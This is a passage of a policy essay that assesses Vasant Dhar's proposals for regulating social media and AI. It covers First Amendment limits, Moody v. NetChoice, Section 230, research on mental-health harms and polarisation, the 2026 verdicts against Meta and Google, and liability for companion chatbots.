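Dhar's complaint that the ban was arbitrary fits Facebook better than Twitter, which cited its existing rule against glorifying violence. In May 2021 the Oversight Board, a panel Facebook set up to review such decisions, held that Facebook had been right to block Trump but had no published rule that allowed an indefinite penalty. In the Musk column, Dhar says he objected to the ban because it rested on feelings rather than a transparent policy, and he asks for warnings and appeals. A company can provide all of these and still write its own rules. The DSA now requires companies in Europe to give reasons and hear complaints.

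Dhar was wrong to write that there is "no alternative" to public-good treatment except doing nothing. Two months later, *Recommendations to the Biden Administration* (2021), from the Center for Business and Human Rights at his own business school, NYU Stern, proposed industry standards and a regulatory structure to support them. Jameel Jaffer, a free-speech lawyer who was a guest on Dhar's podcast, rejected rule by either government or companies, the two options in Dhar's argument. He said that letting either decide the outer limits of debate undermines democracy, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Institute's Jameel Jaffer Discusses the First Amendment and Social Media*. He preferred systemic measures such as privacy law.

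### Public good or utility

Economists call something, such as a lighthouse, a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can keep people from using it. Facebook meets the first condition, since another user takes almost nothing from the others and may even make the network more useful to them. It fails the second because it can exclude people, as it did when it removed Trump. Obama and Dhar evidently used the term more loosely to mean a service on which public life depends.

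Dhar's comparison with public transport, and his word "utility", come closer. A utility usually has high fixed costs and little competition, so the law makes it serve everyone on fair terms. Social networks share some of these features, because people join the network their friends already use. But a household has one water main, whereas many people use several social networks. A water company also delivers the same water to every house, while a feed is useful only because it selects posts. Even a platform that admitted everybody would have to decide which posts to show first.

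Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, draws the line differently in *How to Regulate and Not Regulate Social Media*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute. He would bar basic internet services and payment systems from discriminating, so that they can tell angry politicians that the law leaves them no choice. He thinks social media and search engines should moderate content, because somebody inevitably will.

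### What the First Amendment would do to a feed

Dhar's plan would have protected much of the content that worried him in 2018. American law lets the government punish threats, defamation and the incitement of imminent violence, but not antisemitism as such. A platform under the same rules would have to leave up most of the antisemitic posts on a network like Gab. His "morals as code" could cover only the few kinds of speech that courts let the state forbid, which is much less than Facebook already removes.

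The two halves of Dhar's plan also conflict. He wants the public to decide the rules of discourse and the First Amendment to apply, but the First Amendment exists largely to stop a majority from deciding which opinions people may express. The public could therefore set only neutral rules, such as a limit on how often any account may post.

The Supreme Court has given Dhar's premise some support. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), it described social media as part of the modern public square and struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off it. But that case involved exclusion by a state, and in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) the Court held that a private company does not take on the government's constitutional duties merely by hosting other people's speech. Lawmakers would therefore have to pass a statute to bind the platforms.

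Texas and Florida passed laws restricting content moderation within months of Dhar's op-ed. Texas barred large platforms from removing posts because of the viewpoint they expressed, and Florida barred them from taking down posts by political candidates. NetChoice, a trade association, sued. In July 2024 the Supreme Court set aside both appeals courts' judgments and sent the cases back. According to the Federalist Society's summary, it did so because neither court had properly analysed whether the laws were invalid across their full range of applications. The injunctions against the laws stayed in place, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *SCOTUS Moody Ruling a Win for Online Platforms* (2024).

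The ruling did not settle whether the laws are constitutional, and Goldman (2024), a law professor, expected that to take years. But the majority's reasoning challenges a central part of Dhar's plan. According to the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a state may not interfere with private speakers to advance its own vision of ideological balance, and Texas had no valid interest in correcting the mix of viewpoints on the platforms. If Congress required Facebook to carry Trump for the sake of balance, it would face the same objection. Dhar's best precedent is the cable-television case *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*. In 1997, the Court upheld a requirement to carry local stations because its purpose was to preserve competition.

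*Moody* leaves more room for rules about ranking. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* reads the decision as clearly protecting only the removal or demotion of posts that break a platform's own guidelines. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether ranking posts purely by engagement expresses anything. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let California keep most of its restrictions on personalised feeds for minors for the time being, partly because whether a feed is expressive depends on how it works.

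Audit trails have better prospects than compulsory carriage. According to Protect Democracy's *NetChoice explained*, the Court endorsed a lenient test for rules that make companies disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information", if the burden is not undue. The points for a comment or a share are facts of this kind, but a company's reasons for calling a post hateful may not be. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and treat categories such as hate speech. An American audit trail would probably be safer if it recorded numbers and actions but not justifications.

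### The R Street critique

In *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, published by the free-market R Street Institute, Withrow and Weissmann (2025) argue that regulating algorithms means regulating speech. They say that most misinformation is lawful, so a law against promoting it would leave officials to decide what is true. They also warn of clumsy drafting, citing the Filter Bubble Transparency Act, a 2021 Senate bill that would have made even AllTrails, a hiking app, offer a version that ignores the user's location.

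Dhar wrote in the Musk column that transparent rules would eliminate mistakes in removing and promoting content, but people and software can both misapply a published rule. Withrow and Weissmann point out that a platform with 350 million uploads a day would make hundreds of thousands of errors even at 99.9% accuracy.

They would rather rely on competition. Dissatisfied users have moved to Truth Social, Bluesky and Mastodon, and Bluesky lets people install their own filters. This is a fair answer to Dhar's fear of exclusion, since Trump found another platform, but it does not address his point about externalities. A choice of feeds does not help the school board member if her neighbours prefer the one that shows them the accusation.

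The two sides are closer on transparency. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would give independent experts controlled access to platforms' data. Withrow and Weissmann call the bill perhaps the most thoughtful federal proposal, but they ask who would be liable if a researcher leaked the data. They cite Cambridge Analytica, where an academic misused platform data. Johnson and Kertai (2026), in *Comments to Australia's Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security*, likewise oppose bans on personalised feeds but support appropriate transparency and independent research.

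The platforms' victory in *Moody* also put their legal immunity at risk. Section 230 covers speech that somebody else provides, so it may not protect ranking if ranking is a company's own speech. A federal appeals court reached that conclusion within two months in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a case about a child's death. That reasoning offers a way to hold platforms responsible for harm without the government setting rules for debate.

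## From 2021 to 2026: liability for harm, the evidence, and the extension to AI

Dhar made his case for liability in *Social Media and Social Pathology*, an episode of TRIUM Connects, the podcast of an executive MBA programme that NYU Stern runs with HEC Paris and the London School of Economics. The episode's page is undated, but its reading list includes a magazine article from 21 November 2021, so the episode came out at least ten months after his op-ed on nationalisation.

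According to a summary of his argument, Dhar says society has never set rules for holding platforms responsible for the harms they contribute to. Even if a platform were proven to have caused tens of thousands of cases of depression, leading to hundreds of suicides, he argues that the company would have broken no law and would not be liable.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

An American who sues for negligence must usually prove that the defendant owed her a duty to take reasonable care, that it breached the duty, that the breach caused her harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. If a teenager blames Instagram for her depression, her medical records may prove the harm. To prove a breach, she would have to show that a reasonable company would have designed the app differently, for instance by sending no notifications at night. By 2021, few courts had decided whether a platform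 owes its users such a duty, because Section 230 usually ended the lawsuit first.

Plaintiffs would have trouble proving causation even without Section 230. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 million young people use a platform, that 10% of them would have become depressed anyway, and that the platform raises the share to 11%. It has caused 100,000 cases, more than Dhar imagined. But 1.1 million users are depressed, so the chance that the platform caused any particular case is only about 9%. A civil plaintiff must show that her claim is more likely true than not, so on these figures alone all 1.1 million would lose. The platform would have to more than double the rate of depression before a plaintiff could win on statistics alone. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence about her own life, such as when her symptoms began and how she used the app.

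The gap Dhar describes can therefore exist even if negligence law works as intended. A state can sometimes avoid it by suing over a company's conduct towards the public, without proving which users the company made ill.

### Depression among teenagers

The magazine article was *The Dangerous Experiment on Teen Girls*, by Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist and Dhar's colleague at NYU Stern. Haidt had already discussed a generation's mental health on Dhar's podcast, Brave New World, in March 2021. His argument starts from when teenage depression rose. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), he reports that major depression among American teenage girls has risen by 145% since 2010, as smartphones and Instagram took over their social lives. Facebook's internal research, which a whistleblower leaked in 2021, also suggests harm. About a third of teenage girls who already felt bad about their bodies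 said Instagram made them feel worse.

Timing can't rule out other causes, and girls' beliefs about Instagram don't measure its effect. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) had a better test in *Social Media and Mental Health*. Facebook reached American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, so they could compare students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that didn't yet. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to leave either Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election. Among about 35,000 users, emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and 0.04 for those who left Instagram, compared with people who left for only a week.

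A gain of 0.06 would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd, which hardly anyone would notice. But if depression is the far end of a bell curve and 10% of people are past the threshold, a shift of 0.06 toward depression puts about 11% past it, the same as on the invented platform. So Dhar's tens of thousands of cases are arithmetically plausible.

But they remain unproven. The people who deactivated their accounts were adults, not teenagers. The college study fits Dhar's argument less well than Haidt's, because Facebook had no news feed for nearly all of the period studied, so a recommendation algorithm can't have done the damage. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that research had not shown that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. Haidt answers that experiments on individuals miss much of the harm, since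 a girl who quits alone is cut off from friends who stay. He may be right, but his claim is hard to test without persuading entire schools to quit.

### Polarisation

Joshua Tucker, a political scientist at New York University, came on Dhar's podcast in April 2024. He had helped lead the outside academics who worked with Meta on experiments around the 2020 election. The summary in Brave New World (2024) suggests that people perhaps blame social media too much for polarising society.

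Two of those experiments appeared in 2023. Guess and colleagues, in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones. Nyhan and colleagues, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut how much users saw from people and pages that shared their politics.

The experiments on X are newer. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2025), volunteers installed a browser extension that used AI to find posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms and move them down or up the feed. This method did not need the company's permission. In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid users to switch between X's two standard feeds, a study published as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026).

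| Experiment | Change to the feed | Users and duration | Political effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Newest posts first | About 45,000 on Facebook and Instagram, three months | No detectable change in polarisation |
| Nyhan and colleagues | About a third less from like-minded sources | About 23,000 on Facebook, three months | No detectable change on eight measures of attitudes |
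| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down or up | 1,256 on X, ten days | Feelings towards the other party shifted by about 2 points out of 100 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked or chronological feed | Almost 5,000 on X, seven weeks | Switching to the ranked feed moved some opinions to the right; no significant effect on hostility between parties |

These results conflict less than they seem. A chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook it reduced uncivil posts but increased political and untrustworthy ones, and these effects may have offset each other. Piccardi's team changed only the hostile posts. The 2-point effect they found is about as large as the growth in hostility between American parties over three years, though nobody knows how long it lasts.

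Gauthier's team also found that turning the ranked feed on changed opinions, but turning it off did not change them back. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. An experiment that switches off an algorithm after years of use could therefore find no effect even if the algorithm had once had one. Another reason for caution about the Meta studies is that Bagchi and colleagues (2024) showed Meta had temporarily changed its ranking in late 2020 to suppress untrustworthy news, so the ordinary feed in the comparison had less of it than usual.

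So ranking can change political attitudes, which supports Dhar's attack on algorithmic neutrality. But his 2020 statement that platforms had created division goes well beyond the evidence. The usual remedy of breaking up echo chambers is also risky. Chris Bail, whose book is also on the TRIUM reading list, paid Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted the other side's views, and the Republicans became more conservative.

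Dhar seems to have changed his emphasis but kept his conclusion. Polarisation was central to his op-eds of 2020 and 2021. When he spoke to Baker in 2025, he blamed social media for the harm to children that Haidt describes, and he still wanted companies to be accountable. It is unclear whether Tucker influenced this change. Harm to children is a more sensible basis for a lawsuit than the polarisation of a country, because a depressed teenager can sue.

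### The Los Angeles and New Mexico verdicts

Lawyers had been trying to get around Section 230 for years. *Verdicts against Meta and Google may bring a new era* (Bond, 2026) begins with Matthew Herrick, who sued the dating app Grindr in 2017 after his ex-boyfriend used fake profiles to harass him. Herrick's lawyers argued that the app was a defective product, but the courts dismissed the case under Section 230.

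In May 2021, though, a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit based on a similar argument to proceed. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The court reasoned that the claim concerned a tool Snap had built, not anything a user had posted. So Dhar's claim that the law had nothing to offer was already too strong when he made it.

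On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury applied the theory to social media feeds, finding Meta and Google negligent in designing their apps and in failing to warn users of the risks, according to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court as KGM, said she had become addicted to social media as a child. She had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and she blamed them for her depression, self-harm and body dysmorphic disorder. Her lawyers challenged features such as autoplay instead of particular posts.

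The jury awarded $3 million in damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta liable for 70% and Google for the rest. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that in June the judge refused to grant a new trial, and in July both companies filed notices of appeal. Carter (2026), in *Social Media's Courtroom Losses May Not Last*, doubts that the verdicts will survive. Even if this verdict survives, it does not bind other courts. Jury selection for another Los Angeles trial, against Meta and Snap, began on 28 October, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*.

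New Mexico's case comes closer to Dhar's example, because the state sued and did not have to trace one girl's illness to one app. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, New Mexico jurors ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties. They found that the company knew it was damaging the mental health of children, and that it had hidden what it knew about adults sexually exploiting them on its apps. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid added $567 million and ordered new safeguards (ABC News, *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta*, 2026). They include warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots, and a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18. The order covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal.

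Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to the pollution factories produce. Pollution is the textbook example of an externality, although the children are Meta's users, not bystanders. Neither verdict would help the hypothetical school board member, because her complaint is about a stranger's post.

The sums are also too small to threaten Meta. It made about $60 billion in profit in 2025, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), so the $942 million in New Mexico is less than six days' earnings. The Los Angeles case matters more for what may follow. If each of the roughly 1,600 pending California cases ended with the same award and the same split, Meta would owe about $6.7 billion, or six weeks' profit, not counting the federal cases. Dhar told Baker that companies respond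 to a credible threat of paying for harm. Thousands of plaintiffs might pose such a threat, even though a single plaintiff does not.

### Design, content and the cost of a lawsuit

Mike Masnick's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (Techdirt, 2026) argues that nobody can separate an app's design from its content. Masnick imagines an Instagram with the same scrolling, autoplay and notifications, but on which every video shows paint drying, and argues that nobody would become addicted to it. He concludes that the lawsuits are really about users' posts, which Section 230 protects.

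Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?* presents the opposite thought experiment, in which a platform keeps its posts about eating disorders and self-harm but makes users tap a button to see each one, and turns off autoplay and notifications. The newsletter argues that fewer people would come to harm, although the content would be identical.

Platformer has the stronger argument here. Masnick shows that design isn't sufficient for harm, but negligence law does not require it to be. A negligent driver doesn't escape liability because the road was also icy. Masnick's argument is much stronger against recommendation algorithms, Dhar's main target. A rule against notifications after midnight applies whatever they say, whereas a ranking formula is meant to decide which posts people see. In another piece, Techdirt calls a recommendation the company's opinion about what a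 user wants to see, and therefore protected speech. It cites *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, in which a court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia had no duty to check whether the mushrooms were safe to eat. But that publisher did not know about the book's mistake, while the New Mexico jury decided that Meta knew about the harm.

Biedscheid's order shows why the feed is hard for a court to regulate. He left autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations alone because Meta's competitors use them too, and restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. With only one defendant, he couldn't restrict the whole industry at once, as a legislature could.

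Masnick also objects to the test for causation. The Los Angeles jury had to decide only whether negligence was "a substantial factor" in KGM's harm, and she had other traumas in her life. His objection is fair, given the small average effects. But he goes too far when he says that researchers have looked for a causal link and failed every time, because the college study and the deactivation experiment both found a weak one.

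Masnick's warning about evidence deserves more attention from supporters of Dhar's audit trails. Employees' written concerns about safety were among the most damaging exhibits in both trials, and Masnick expects company lawyers to respond by discouraging such records. If so, liability would deprive regulators of information they need, unless the law also required companies to keep these records.

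The Cato Institute objected a month before the verdicts. In *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230 Protections*, Inserra (2026) argues that platforms facing liability will remove lawful posts to be safe. His example is FOSTA, a 2018 law that withdrew some of Section 230's protection to fight sex trafficking. He says it silenced much legitimate discussion of sex. Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the bill's passage. But FOSTA concerned what people post, so it is a better argument against liability for content than against liability for autoplay.

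Inserra also fears for small companies. He estimates that getting a case dismissed under Section 230 usually costs $15,000 to $40,000, while Techdirt puts the cost of winning on First Amendment grounds at $5 million to $10 million. Meta could easily pay that larger sum, but it would ruin a small forum. Inserra also cites a 2019 study in which 28% of social media start-ups succeeded, compared with 8% of those in digital music, where the law gives less protection. Music start-ups also have to pay for songs, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of liability. The difference in legal costs is the better argument, and Techdirt made the same complaint about Dhar's identity checks in 2018. A statute could exempt small sites, but ordinary negligence law has no exemption based on size.

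### From feeds to chatbots

In his 2025 book *Thinking with Machines*, Dhar applies what he learned from social media to AI. He explained how in the interview with Baker, which the Wall Street Journal released on 4 December 2025 as an episode of Baker's *Free Expression*. He said that people should not leave power with the companies that run AI and expect them to do the right thing, because history shows that they often don't.

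The book divides the governance of AI into restrictions, obligations and rights. Restrictions are things no machine may do, and Dhar's example is a robot that comes to arrest someone at home for not paying taxes. Obligations include a duty of care, like the one a doctor or therapist owes a patient. For rights, Dhar imagines a program that runs a business so well that it carries on after the owner dies, and asks whether it could sign contracts or fire the board.

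He worries most about children who come to believe that a chatbot cares about them, and expects the harm to be that of social media "on steroids". He mentioned Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in 2024 after forming an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. Dhar exaggerated when he said that no duty of care yet existed in AI and that nobody had begun to think about it. Two months earlier, California had passed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and lets people sue if a violation injures them. In May 2025 a federal judge had also allowed most of the lawsuit by Setzer's mother to go ahead. The companies she sued settled in January 2026, so no appeals court tested her legal theory.

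Liability may suit chatbots better than feeds. A chatbot's words come from the company's own software, so Section 230 is a weaker defence. Causation is also easier to investigate, because a teenager's conversation with a chatbot leaves a transcript, whereas a feed shows her thousands of posts by strangers. The transcript is close to the audit trail Dhar wanted from Facebook.

He is now warier of rules made in advance. He told Baker that trying to pre-empt particular uses can hamper innovation, but that having no accountability at all is irresponsible. He thinks the law should mainly settle who is liable "when things go wrong". He makes an exception for the robot at the door, because he thinks that case concerns the kind of society people want, not innovation.

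His earlier proposals mostly set rules in advance. Partial nationalisation differs most from his later view, because it would have imposed rules on how companies run their core business. Identity checks and audit trails fit that view more easily, since they leave companies free to design what they like and give a court the evidence it needs afterwards.

Dhar's own rule about the cost of error, however, would have him ask for proof of safety before a chatbot talks to a suicidal 14-year-old, even though the threat of a lawsuit may make its maker more careful. Such a chatbot belongs beside medical diagnosis on his map, where no award of damages makes up for an error.
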